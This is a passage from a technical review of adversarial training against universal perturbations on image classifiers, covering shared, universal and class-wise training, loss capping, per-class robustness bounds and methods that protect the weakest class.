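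On CIFAR-10, each training step worked as follows:

1. Split the batch into heaps and start a random pattern for each.
2. Average the gradient of the loss over the images in a heap, and change each pixel of the heap's pattern by half the budget in the direction that raises the average loss.
3. Clip the pattern to the budget, and repeat from step 2 until the pattern has had four updates.
4. Add each pattern to the images in its heap and adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss.

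The objective combines the worst loss on a heap with the loss on clean images:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sigma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\xi\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} L(\theta,\, x_i+\xi,\, y_i)\Big] + (1-\sigma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

The weight σ sets how much robustness counts relative to clean accuracy. A pattern computed for 64 images doesn't have to work on any others, so it takes only a few steps to find. It is still closer to a universal perturbation than a pattern computed for a single image, because it has to work on all 64 and can't be tailored to each one.

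Mummadi and colleagues measured robustness by searching for the smallest budget at which a universal pattern caused 75% error. For an undefended ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, that budget was 14.9. They trained many networks with different values of ε, σ and s. The table compares some networks with nearly the same clean accuracy, and includes one that loses no clean accuracy.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Budget needed for 75% error |
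|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| Shared, s = 64, mild setting | 93.4% | 22.7 |
| Per-instance (s = 1) | 89.7% | 38.1 |
| Shared, s = 8 | 90.1% | 36.6 |
| Shared, s = 64 | 89.9% | 44.1 |

At about 90% clean accuracy, shared training with s = 64 nearly triples the budget an attacker needs. Per-instance training, which Mummadi and colleagues call surprisingly effective, achieves most of that gain. They report that, at equal accuracy, shared training raises the required budget by roughly 5 units more than per-instance training does. In preliminary experiments, heaps larger than 64 added little further robustness.

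The individual figures are noisy. Another network trained with s = 64 had a clean accuracy of 90.6%, but the attacker needed a budget of only 37.6 to reach 75% error, so 44.1 is at the favourable end of a range. These budgets are also upper limits, since a better attack might reach 75% error with a smaller one. A network may lose much of its accuracy at much smaller budgets, because 75% error is close to complete failure on a ten-class problem.

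Forcing an attacker to use a large perturbation budget is useful even when the attack succeeds, because the pattern becomes visible. Against the networks that Mummadi and colleagues trained with the largest budgets, the pattern hid the cat in their example picture so completely that a person could not have classified the image either.

They also tested the method on 200 ImageNet classes with a wide residual network. The undefended network had 77.6% clean accuracy and reached 75% error at a perturbation budget of 8.4. Shared training with s = 32 raised that budget to about 15 at almost the same accuracy, and to 25.6 at 72.7% accuracy. The closest per-instance network reached 75% error at a budget of 23.9 and had 71.8% clean accuracy, so sharing helped modestly here too.

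Mummadi and colleagues' results conflict with those of Pérolat and colleagues, who found per-instance training useless on CIFAR-10. When Mummadi and colleagues reran two earlier defences, fine-tuning and fictitious play, on the same dataset, both did worse against a gradient-based attack than every version of shared training, including per-instance training. Pérolat and colleagues suspected that their budget of 16 was too large for per-instance training, but per-instance networks that Mummadi and colleagues trained with a budget of 14 withstood universal patterns well above 16. The two groups used different networks and training schedules, and the rerun of fictitious play took its patterns from an older attack algorithm, so the disagreement may come from the set-up. Even so, it makes the failure that Pérolat and colleagues reported a weak argument against per-instance training.

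Shared training also changed the kind of error a universal pattern caused. On the ImageNet classes, an untargeted pattern made the undefended network assign nearly all images to the same wrong class, while the hardened networks spread their wrong labels over many more classes. This suggests that hardening makes a universal pattern less likely to act like an image of one dominant class, but an attacker who optimises for a chosen label may still succeed.

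### Universal adversarial training

Shared training computes new patterns for every batch and then throws them away. Shafahi and colleagues keep a single pattern throughout training and improve it a little each time. This lets them work directly on the min-max objective at the start of this section. Their algorithm alternates between the two players:

1. Add the current pattern δ to every image in the batch.
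2. Update the weights once to reduce the average loss.
3. Compute how the average loss changes with each pixel of δ, and update δ once to raise that loss.
4. Clip δ to the budget and carry it over to the next batch.

The pattern update is

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathbb{E}_{x \in B}[\nabla_\delta L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)]\big)\Big)$$

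where B is the batch. Each pixel moves by the whole budget in one step. With ε = 8, a pixel of the pattern that starts at 0 can therefore take only the values −8, 0 and 8, and two updates are enough to take it from one extreme to the other. The pattern can change quickly when the network begins to resist it.

Mummadi and colleagues doubted whether a pattern that receives only one update at a time could keep up with the changing weights. Whether it can depends on the update rule. With plain gradient steps, whose size depends on the gradient, updating the pattern made no visible difference to accuracy during training, and the resulting network was relatively vulnerable. The sign-based rule made the pattern stronger. Shafahi and colleagues then tested the finished networks against newly computed universal attacks, so the good results below do not merely reflect resistance to the training pattern.

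| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack | Cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 1 |
| Per-instance, one step | 91.42% | 51.0% | about 2 |
| Per-instance, seven steps | 87.25% | 86.1% | about 8 |
| Universal, alternating | 93.5% | 91.8% | about 2 |
| Universal, simultaneous | 93.5% | 86.1% | about 1 |

The simultaneous version in the last row needs less computation. The alternating algorithm calculates gradients twice per batch, first for the weights and then for the pattern. The simultaneous version gets both from one calculation and updates the weights and the pattern together. On CIFAR-10, it makes the model about as robust as seven-step per-instance training does, with roughly an eighth of the computation and higher clean accuracy.

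The method takes little enough compute that Shafahi and colleagues could use it on all of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 10. A normally trained AlexNet, an early and fairly small network, had 56.4% clean accuracy and 3.9% under attack. Alternating training lowered clean accuracy to 49.5% but raised accuracy under attack to 42.0%. The simultaneous version takes less compute but reached only 28.3% under attack, a much larger loss of robustness relative to alternating training than on CIFAR-10. For the larger ResNet-101, alternating training raised accuracy under attack from 7.23% to 74.43%.

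### Capping the loss

Both Shafahi and colleagues and Mummadi and colleagues had to solve a problem with the cross-entropy. It has no upper limit, so an attacker who maximises the average can do very well by making the network extremely wrong about a few images and leaving the rest alone. They therefore limit what each image can contribute:

$$\hat{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \min\{L(\theta, x+\delta, y),\ \beta\}$$

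Suppose that a pattern gives one image out of ten a loss of 13.8, which means that the network assigns the correct class a probability of about one in a million. The other nine images keep a loss of 0.1, so the average is 1.47. A second pattern gives all ten images a loss of 1.2, and the network misclassifies every one of them with moderate confidence. Maximising the uncapped average loss would select the first pattern. Capping each image's loss at β = 9 lowers the first pattern's average to 0.99, so maximising the capped loss would select the second pattern, which fools the network on all ten images.

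Shafahi and colleagues introduced the cap for their attack, which did more damage to the network Inception-V3 on ImageNet with β = 9 than with no cap. Mummadi and colleagues use a much lower value, β = −log 0.2, or about 1.6, so pushing the probability of the correct class below 20% brings no further gain. The cap matters especially for shared patterns, because the images in a heap favour different changes to the pattern, and without a cap a few images could dominate at the expense of the rest.

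The cap resembles the clamped loss in selective attacks, but here it spreads the damage over as many images as possible, whatever their class.

### One perturbation per class

A single training pattern does not affect every class equally. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) added one universal perturbation to the CIFAR-10 test images and measured an undefended ResNet-18's accuracy on each class. Accuracy fell for every class except "bird". On CIFAR-100, many classes kept a high accuracy under a pattern that sharply reduced accuracy on most of the others.

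Universal adversarial training did not remove the imbalance. In a ResNet-18 hardened with a single pattern, accuracy under attack was relatively low for birds, cats, deer and dogs, even though the pattern had spared birds in the undefended network. One possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that the pattern contained bird-like features, as the earlier finding about dominant features would suggest. Such a pattern would leave birds recognisable, and a network that learned to discount it might also lose some of its ability to recognise real birds.

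Benz and colleagues respond by giving each class its own pattern. With C classes and a pattern ν_c for each, their algorithm addresses the problem

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\nu_1\|,\dots,\|\nu_C\| \le \varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta,\, x_i+\nu_{y_i},\, y_i)$$

The index y_i means that each training image receives the pattern for its correct class, so every bird image gets the bird pattern. One gradient calculation then provides the updates for the weights and all the patterns, as in the simultaneous version of universal training. Before hardening, such patterns reduced accuracy on every CIFAR-10 class to around 10% or less, so the model had an effective pattern to train against for each class.

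The table gives their results for wide residual networks with a budget of 8. Each pair of numbers is the accuracy on clean images, then the accuracy under a universal attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% / 20.2% | 81.9% / 5.4% | 97.6% / 49.6% |
| Per-instance | 86.8% / 86.1% | 60.5% / 59.8% | – |
| Universal | 94.4% / 89.8% | 76.0% / 71.8% | 89.0% / 81.3% |
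| Class-wise universal | 94.9% / 94.8% | 77.1% / 74.0% | 91.0% / 90.4% |

Class-wise training gives the highest accuracy under attack on all three datasets and the highest clean accuracy of the hardened networks. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowers its accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. Accuracy under attack also becomes more even across classes because the weak classes improve considerably. The benefit is less consistent with the smaller ResNet-18, where accuracy under attack rises from 88.5% to 93.0% on CIFAR-10 but only from 66.8% to 68.2% on CIFAR-100.

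The ImageNet-10 result, which comes from ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, needs some caution. The undefended network still classified 49.6% of the attacked images correctly, so the attack was much less damaging than on the CIFAR datasets and was an easier test for a hardened network.

Results on ten classes also don't show whether the method scales. A batch of 256 images drawn from all 1,000 ImageNet classes would leave out most classes, so most patterns would not be updated. On CIFAR-100, a batch of 128 would contain one or two images per class on average, so each update would be closer to one for an individual image than to one for a whole class.

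The class-wise patterns serve a different purpose from the selective attacks of the previous section, though they look similar. Benz and colleagues point out that an attacker could not use the class-wise patterns without knowing each image's class, and that these patterns still harm other classes strongly. A network hardened this way has learned from patterns that were each built for one class, but none of them was optimised to leave the other classes unaffected.

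### Cost and clean accuracy

The older methods are the slowest. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Mummadi and colleagues, one pass through the training data took an average of 3,118 seconds for fine-tuning on precomputed patterns and 3,840 seconds for fictitious play, including the time to compute the patterns. Shared training took 189 seconds, the same as per-instance training, because a batch needs the same number of gradient calculations however many images share a pattern.

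The survey by Zhang and colleagues reports that shared training takes 20 times as much computation as normal training. Under the survey's K + 1 rule, the four attack steps used on CIFAR-10 would take only about five times as much, so the figure of 20 probably assumes a longer attack. Universal training takes about twice the normal computation in its alternating version and almost no extra in its simultaneous version. Class-wise training also needs only one gradient calculation per batch, but must store a pattern for every class.

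Per-instance training reduces clean accuracy the most. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the wide network's accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for universal training and 4.8 for the class-wise version. This is the strongest practical reason to train on shared patterns, since a developer is unlikely to accept a classifier that misclassifies an additional fifth of ordinary inputs to guard against an attack that may never happen.

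The published figures can't be used to rank shared training against universal training, because Mummadi and colleagues report the budget that causes 75% error, while Shafahi and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed budget on different networks. Results from the other papers are easier to compare but still vary. Benz and colleagues reimplemented universal training because the original code had not been released, and their version reached 89.8% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with the original 91.8%.

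Training a network specifically against universal patterns also leaves it vulnerable to per-instance attacks. The network that Shafahi and colleagues hardened with sign-based updates classified only 17.21% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a 20-step per-instance attack. When they used the Adam update rule instead, the network was nearly as accurate against universal patterns (91.6%), but its accuracy under the per-instance attack was only 2.57%.

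Mummadi and colleagues argue that a perturbation made for one image can both add features of a wrong class and erase features of the right one, such as the edges of a particular window. An attacker building a universal perturbation does not know which images it will be applied to, so the perturbation can only add features. By this explanation, training on perturbations shared across many images teaches the network to withstand added features but does little to help when an attacker removes existing ones.

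### Later variants

Later methods try to make the training perturbations more specific or to avoid computing universal patterns. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes one of the more specific methods, "curvature-aware category adversarial training". Its premise is that a pattern built to fool every class carries excess perturbation associated with other categories, and that training on it leads to more errors. The method builds a separate perturbation mask for each category and runs the maximisation and minimisation in parallel to save time. According to the survey, it defended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers better than earlier methods and trained more efficiently.

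*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* takes the second approach. It starts from the observation that universal patterns lower the entropy of a network's deeper layers. Entropy here measures how evenly activity is spread over a layer's units, after a rescaling that makes their activities p_k add up to 1:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy is 1.39 if four units each have a share of 0.25, and 0.17 if one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. A low value means a few features dominate the layer.

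The method changes clean images, within a budget, so that they produce low entropy in a deep layer. It then fine-tunes the network to label these images correctly, while a second loss term preserves accuracy on unchanged images. The inner problem is to minimize entropy rather than maximize loss, separately for each image. The developer needs at most 5% of the training data and no universal patterns, and can apply the method to a trained network obtained from someone else. The method's published tests use targeted attacks on all classes.

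## Does average robustness protect a single chosen class?

Most of the accuracies in the previous section are averages over all classes. Such an average limits the damage a pattern can do to one class, but the limit loosens as the number of classes grows. Adversarial training also leaves some classes much weaker than others.

### The order of the risks

Mummadi and colleagues compare the universal risk from the previous section with two other risks for the same network and budget. The clean risk is the average error on unchanged images, and the per-instance risk is the average error when the attacker may choose a separate perturbation for every image. They prove that

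$$\text{clean risk} \;\le\; \text{universal risk} \;\le\; \text{per-instance risk}$$

The universal risk cannot be lower than the clean risk, because an attacker limited to one pattern can choose the empty one, δ = 0. The second inequality holds because a per-instance attacker can use the same pattern on every input, as the previous section noted.

Shared adversarial training uses one pattern for each heap of inputs, so its perturbations fall between input-specific and universal ones. If the attacker finds the best pattern for every heap, and each larger heap joins two smaller ones, doubling the heap size cannot raise the risk, because the attacker could already have used the larger heap's pattern on both smaller heaps. Training on larger heaps therefore targets a quantity closer to the universal risk.

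### A limit from per-class robustness

These risks are averages over the whole dataset, while a source-to-sink attack concerns one class. None of the papers discussed here states the two bounds below, but both follow from the definitions. Write e_c(δ) for the error on images of class c when they carry the pattern δ:

$$e_c(\delta) = \Pr\big(\hat{k}(x+\delta) \neq c \;\big|\; y = c\big)$$

Every source image that the classifier assigns to the sink counts as an error, so the source fooling ratio κ_t cannot exceed e_s(δ), where s is the source class. That error cannot exceed the class-conditional risk U_s, the highest error that any allowed pattern can cause on source images. Applying the argument of Mummadi and colleagues to the source images alone shows that U_s cannot exceed A_s, the per-instance risk of the source class:

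$$\kappa_t(\delta) \;\le\; e_s(\delta) \;\le\; U_s \;\le\; A_s$$

For example, if a network classifies 70% of "turn right" signs correctly no matter which allowed perturbation each sign receives, then no allowed source-to-sink pattern can make it classify more than 30% of them as "turn left".

### A limit from overall accuracy

Papers on universal perturbations usually report overall accuracy and not A_s or U_s. Suppose there are C equally frequent classes, so that the overall error E(δ) is the plain average of the class errors. If a selective attack leaves every other class at its clean error, only the source class contributes to the change:

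$$E(\delta) - E(0) = \frac{1}{C}\big(e_s(\delta) - e_s(0)\big)$$

Let Δ be the worst-case fall in overall accuracy, meaning the largest fall that any allowed pattern can cause. The left side cannot exceed Δ, so

$$\kappa_t(\delta) \;\le\; e_s(0) + C\,\Delta$$

Source fooling is at most the source's clean error plus C times the worst-case fall in overall accuracy. If the classes are not equally frequent, the factor is one divided by the source's share of the images instead of C. In the invented traffic-sign test from the first section, 100 of the 2,100 images came from the source class, so the factor is 21. The 94 misread "turn right" signs lowered overall accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points.

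The formula depends on the assumption about the other classes. If the pattern also lowers their accuracy, they account for part of the overall fall, and the source can lose less than the formula allows. If the pattern raises their accuracy, the source can lose more. Without any assumption, the only limit is that κ_t cannot exceed C times the overall error under attack.

The table applies the formula to the wide residual networks that Benz and colleagues tested in their work on class-wise universal training, with a budget of 8.

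| Training and dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack | Fall | Extra error allowed on one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wise, CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.8% | 0.1 points | 1 point |
| Universal, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 89.8% | 4.6 points | 46 points |
| Per-instance, CIFAR-10 | 86.8% | 86.1% | 0.7 points | 7 points |
| Class-wise, ImageNet-10 | 91.0% | 90.4% | 0.6 points | 6 points |
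| Class-wise, CIFAR-100 | 77.1% | 74.0% | 3.1 points | No limit |
| Per-instance, CIFAR-100 | 60.5% | 59.8% | 0.7 points | 70 points |

The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of ten classes, so a fall of 0.1 points in accuracy is ten images. Even if all ten belong to the source class, that class loses only 1%. Rounding could hide a fall of nearly 0.2 points, which would raise the loss to nearly 2%. On CIFAR-100, a fall of 3.1 points is 310 images and each class has only 100, so the attack could make the model misclassify every image in three classes. On ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images per class, a fall of 0.1 points is also 50 images, so near-perfect average robustness can hide the loss of a whole class.

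Even the CIFAR-10 figure is no guarantee. The formula requires the largest accuracy drop that any allowed pattern can cause, but the table gives only the largest drop that one attack found. If the attack missed a stronger pattern, the true limit is higher. A pattern that made the model misclassify every image of one CIFAR-10 class and left the other nine classes unaffected would lower overall accuracy by almost 10 points. Benz and colleagues found no such pattern, but they searched for one that raises the average loss over all classes, and such a search can stop before finding one that targets a single class.

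The measurements by Mummadi and colleagues are noisy. Two of their per-instance networks have similar clean accuracy (64.5% and 62.2%), yet the attack needed a budget of 93 to cause 75% error on one and only 64 on the other. The networks may really differ that much, or the attack may have missed effective patterns for the network that needed 93.

### What the bounds mean for attack and defence

An attacker who must leave the other classes unaffected has fewer perturbations to choose from than an unrestricted attacker. The best selective attack therefore can't fool the source class more often than the best unrestricted attack. The ablation in the second section is consistent with this, since removing the loss term for other classes raised source fooling on both datasets.

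A developer can use this to test a defence without building a selective attack. For each class, they compute the strongest universal pattern they can from images of that class alone and measure the class's error. If the error stays low for every class, and the attack is close to the best possible, no selective pattern within the budget can do much harm.

Benz and colleagues came close to running this test. They hardened a network with class-wise training, computed a new pattern against it for each class, and published pictures of these patterns. But the accuracies they report for hardened networks come from a single pattern applied to every class.

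Despite the ordering of attacks, training against universal patterns does not automatically protect against selective ones. In universal training, the inner maximisation searches for the pattern with the highest average loss. Suppose one pattern raises the error by 12 points on each of ten classes, while another raises it by 100 points on one class and has no effect on the others. The first raises the average error by 12 points and the second by 10, so the training algorithm picks the broad pattern, and the network may never be trained on the concentrated one. With 1,000 classes, the concentrated pattern would raise the average by only 0.1 points, and the algorithm would choose almost any broad pattern over it.

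The cap on the loss can strengthen this tendency. Suppose that every image in a ten-class problem starts with a loss of 0.05, so the network gives the correct class a probability of 95%. Mummadi and colleagues cap the loss at about 1.61, so a pattern that makes the network misclassify every image in one class adds at most 1.56 to the loss of a tenth of the images, or about 0.16 to the average loss. A second pattern might raise every image's loss to 0.25. This would add 0.20 to the average loss, but the network would still give each correct class a probability of 78% and make no errors. The maximisation would therefore select the second pattern, even though it is harmless.

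Class-wise training partly avoids this problem because it computes a separate pattern for each class. But the network is still trained to minimise the average loss over classes, so small improvements on the other classes can offset a high loss on one.

### How unequal the classes are

Adversarial training produces networks with weak classes, and the best measurements of this come from per-instance training and attacks. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with per-instance perturbations with a budget of 8. The table shows the two classes with the highest error rates after normal training and the two with the lowest.

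| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Automobile | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

After ordinary training, the attack succeeded on every image of every class, so adversarial training helped all four classes, but it helped automobiles almost four times as much as cats. It also raised the error on clean images by 23.5 percentage points for cats and only 4.3 for automobiles. The average error under attack was 56.4%, which describes neither class well. Xu and colleagues saw similar gaps with a larger network, another way of measuring perturbation size, and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

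By the per-class bound, these errors are upper limits on source fooling. If the per-instance attack was close to the best possible, a source-to-sink pattern could move at most about 34% of automobiles and 83% of cats to the sink. The limit for cats rules out very little. It may also be far above what such a pattern could achieve, since one pattern for all cats is much less flexible than a separate perturbation for each.

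Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) warn in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* that an average can give a false sense of robustness because an attacker can concentrate on the vulnerable class. They found that the same classes tend to be weak in different networks. For each of five adversarially trained ImageNet networks, they measured how far each class's accuracy lay from the average. The similarity of these deviations between any two networks was above 0.92, where 1 means identical proportions. An attacker who doesn't know the target network may therefore be able to find its weak classes by studying a substitute.

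Benz and colleagues suggest that a class is weak when another class has very similar features. Networks mistake cats for dogs about as often as dogs for cats, and on CIFAR-100 most mistakes stay within groups of related classes, such as people. Such similarities might help an attacker choose a sink, but they don't guarantee success, as the weak result for the two similar "no passing" signs in the second section shows.

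Newer training methods have raised average robustness, but the weakest classes still lag far behind. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested strong published networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four per-instance attacks. With a budget of 8, a large CIFAR-10 network trained on a million extra generated images classified 63.3% of attacked images correctly on average, but only 35.1% in its weakest class. On Tiny-ImageNet, with 200 classes, the average was 31.3% and the weakest class had 0%, so the per-class bound guarantees that class no protection.

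*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 22 adversarially trained networks from the public leaderboard RobustBench. It used each network's confidence, rather than attacks, to estimate a lower limit on the overall length of the perturbation needed to change each decision, then averaged these limits for each class. Cats had the lowest average in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks and dogs in the other four, while automobiles had the highest in ten.

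Shah and colleagues also report that more robust networks are more unequal, but this depends on how one measures inequality. The gap between the best and worst class tends to grow with the average score, but larger scores leave room for larger gaps. Their other measure, a Gini coefficient that divides by the average, tends to fall as the average score rises. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest average score has the lowest Gini coefficient (0.105), and its weakest class scores higher than the weakest class of any other network. One of the least robust networks has a coefficient of 0.327. These results don't support the idea that greater average robustness makes the weakest class worse off.

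In two of the five ImageNet networks, the weakest class scored 0.000. A class scores this low only if, even without a perturbation, the network misclassifies almost all of the class's images or classifies them correctly by a negligible margin. The score therefore reflects a failure of clean accuracy as well as of robustness, but this failure can't be seen in an average over 1,000 classes.

### Why the hard classes lose out

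Xu and colleagues explain the inequality with a simple model that can be solved exactly. Two equally common classes form clouds of points centred on opposite sides of zero, at equal distances from it. One class is more spread out, which makes it harder to classify. They prove that, compared with the linear classifier that has the lowest clean error, the one with the lowest error under attack has a higher clean error on the spread-out class and a lower one on the compact class.

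A one-dimensional example with made-up numbers shows the mechanism. The compact class is centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the spread-out class is centred at 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier assigns points below a threshold to the compact class and points above it to the spread-out class. The attacker may move each point by up to 1.

| Threshold | Compact: clean error | Spread-out: clean error | Compact: error under attack | Spread-out: error under attack |
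|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 (lowest clean error) | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| 0.24 (lowest error under attack) | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% |

Choosing the threshold for robustness lowers the average error under attack from 25.3% to 23.0%, but raises the spread-out class's error under attack from 25.1% to 35.2%. The compact class has more points near the threshold, so moving the threshold towards the spread-out class protects more points than it exposes, and the average improves. An attacker interested only in the spread-out class would therefore succeed more often against the network with the better average.

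The example also shows that the per-class bound can be exact. A shift of −1 is the worst perturbation for every point of the spread-out class, so one universal pattern causes 35.2% error on that class, as much as separately chosen perturbations would. The same shift moves the compact class away from the threshold and lowers its error from 1.3% to 0.1%, so the attack harms only the spread-out class. It does slightly more damage than the overall-accuracy bound allows, because the compact class improves instead of keeping its clean error.

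In a deep network, the worst perturbation usually differs between images of the same class. The more it varies, the further the class-conditional risk falls below the per-instance risk.

### Training for the weakest class

One response is to give weak classes more weight during training. After each pass through the data, Benz and colleagues raised a class's weight by 0.05 if its accuracy was below average and lowered it by 0.05 if it was above. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the gap between average accuracy under attack and that of the weakest class, cats, from more than 30 points to about 15. But average accuracy under attack fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 78.9% to 75%. Accuracy on attacked cat images rose by only about 7 points, so more than half of the reduction in the gap came from the lower average.

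They also tried protecting one chosen class by fixing its weight, though only in ordinary training. With a weight of 50 for cats, clean accuracy on cats rose from 83.7% to 93.1%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 80.2%. With a weight of 100, accuracy on cats was 97.0% and overall accuracy was 60.9%. Such a network probably labels many other images as cats, which would make "cat" an easier sink for an attacker.

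The Fair Robust Learning method of Xu and colleagues sets a limit on how far any class's error may exceed the average. It divides the error under attack into clean error, from images the network already gets wrong, and attack-induced error, from images it gets wrong only when attacked. When a class exceeds the limit, the method gives more weight to its clean error, its attack-induced error, or both. Xu and colleagues found that giving more weight to a class's attack-induced error reduced that error but increased the class's clean error. Training the class with a larger perturbation budget worked better, so the full method combines reweighting with larger budgets.

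In the CIFAR-10 test, error under attack fell from 82.7% to 69.5% in the worst class and from 56.4% to 52.7% on average. But average error on clean images rose from 15.5% to 17.0%.

Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, optimise the weakest class directly. Their worst-class adversarial training addresses the problem

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{0 \le c \le C}\ A_c(\theta)$$

where A_0 is the per-instance risk over the whole dataset and the other A_c are the risks of the individual classes. They measure risk by the loss, as in the training methods of the previous section. Including the whole dataset as an extra "class" keeps the average from being ignored. The algorithm repeats four steps:

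1. Compute the adversarial loss for each class and for the whole training set.
2. Update the network with a weighted sum of the gradients of these losses.
3. Measure the same losses on separate validation images.
4. Increase the weights of the classes whose validation losses have been high so far.

The weight of class c before round t is

$$w_c^{t} = \frac{\exp\big(\eta \sum_{i<t} L_c^{i}\big)}{\sum_{k=0}^{C} \exp\big(\eta \sum_{i<t} L_k^{i}\big)}$$

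where L_c^i is the validation loss of class c in round i and η sets how strongly the weights respond. With η = 0.1, if the loss on cats exceeds the loss on automobiles by 1 in each of ten rounds, cats end up with 2.7 times the weight. After 30 such rounds, the ratio is about 20. The sum makes a persistent weakness count for more than a single bad round.

The next table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8. The starting values come from TRADES, a widely used form of per-instance training. Li and Liu ran the first four comparisons themselves, including those with the earlier methods.

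| Method | Network | Average under attack | Weakest class under attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights (Benz and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 48.6% → 40.3% | 21.7% → 29.2% | 82.1% → 76.3% |
| Fair Robust Learning (Xu and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 48.6% → 45.9% | 21.7% → 26.1% | 82.1% → 80.7% |
| Worst-class training (Li and Liu) | ResNet-18 | 48.6% → 46.0% | 21.7% → 30.1% | 82.1% → 81.0% |
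| Worst-class training (Li and Liu) | Wide ResNet | 51.2% → 49.1% | 20.9% → 30.7% | 84.5% → 83.7% |
| Spectral regularisation (Jin and colleagues) | Wide ResNet | 52.5% → 53.5% | 23.2% → 36.3% | – |

Worst-class training raises the weakest class's accuracy under attack by 8 to 10 points and lowers the average by about 2 to 3 points. Applying it more strongly, with η = 0.5 instead of 0.1, raised the ResNet-18's weakest class by only one more point and lowered the average by another two.

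Jin and colleagues identify one reason why weighting has limited success. The class that is weakest on the training images may not be the weakest on new ones, and some weighting methods make this mismatch worse. They instead use a confusion matrix, whose entries give the share of each true class that the network assigns to each wrong label under attack. The entries for one true class add up to that class's error. Their method penalises the matrix's spectral norm, a measure of its overall size that also limits the largest class error, so it needs no explicit class weights. Two passes of fine-tuning were enough to produce the result in the table.

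The gains were smaller on stronger networks. On the large CIFAR-10 network trained with generated images, spectral regularisation raised the weakest class from 35.1% to 39.3% but lowered the average from 63.3% to 62.7%. In Jin and colleagues' tests on another strong network, Fair Robust Learning raised the weakest class from 25.8% to at most 28.6% and cut the average from 56.2% to about 46.5%.

With many classes, the improvement almost disappears. On CIFAR-100, the methods that Jin and colleagues compared raised the weakest class's robust accuracy from 1% to between 2% and 4%. On Tiny-ImageNet, their own method raised it from 0% to 4%. An attack could still fool the model on up to 96% of that class's images, so the defence offers no practical protection.

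Other methods refine the same idea. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) derives an exact formula for the most damaging class weights, so that training can optimise the weights and the network together. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes balance adversarial training, which corrects for differences between source classes and for attacks' tendency to end in some wrong classes more often than others. The second correction is relevant to the sink, which is not considered in methods based only on each class's total error.

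All these methods train on per-instance perturbations, so they lower the ceiling A_s and not necessarily the class-conditional risk U_s, which limits a universal pattern more tightly. An objective aimed at U_s would combine worst-class training with class-wise universal patterns:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{c}\ \max_{\|\nu_c\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} L(\theta,\, x_i+\nu_c,\, y_i)$$

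Here N_c is the number of training images in class c and ν_c is the pattern for that class. The objective differs from class-wise universal training only because it uses the worst class instead of the average. The training patterns can affect other classes too, because an unrestricted pattern is at least as strong against its own class as any selective one. But with 1,000 classes, this objective would be at least as hard to scale as class-wise universal training.

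## How do defended models fare when every input is pushed to one target?

Researchers have also tested defences against targeted universal perturbations. Of the attacks that defences have been tested against extensively, this one is the most similar to a source-to-sink attack, because the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. But the attacker aims to change the predictions for every class, not just selected source classes, so the results are only indirect evidence about source-to-sink attacks.

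### Imposing one street scene on every image

Mummadi and colleagues tested adversarial training on semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to each pixel of an image. They used Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Following an earlier attack, they took the correct pixel labels of one scene as the target and searched for a universal perturbation that would make the network output those labels for any image. They counted the attack as successful if, on average, more than 95% of pixels received their target labels.

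They made two hardened versions of an ordinary segmentation network, fine-tuning one with per-instance perturbations and the other with perturbations shared by groups of five images. They chose the settings so that both versions scored about 45% on clean images, compared with 49.3% for the original, in intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the correct ones. The table shows the smallest budget at which their search found a successful attack.

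| Training | Universal, fixed target scene | Universal, any wrong labels | Separate perturbation per image, fixed target scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.9 | 8.5 | about 3 |
| Per-instance | 62.5 | 25 | 11 |
| Shared by five images | 111.7 | 47.8 | 5.9 |

Per-instance training roughly triples the budget a universal attacker needs, and shared training raises it by a factor of 5.6. These factors are almost the same whether or not the attacker targets a particular scene. Because the training perturbations were untargeted, the experiment is good evidence that resistance to untargeted universal patterns carries over to a fixed target.

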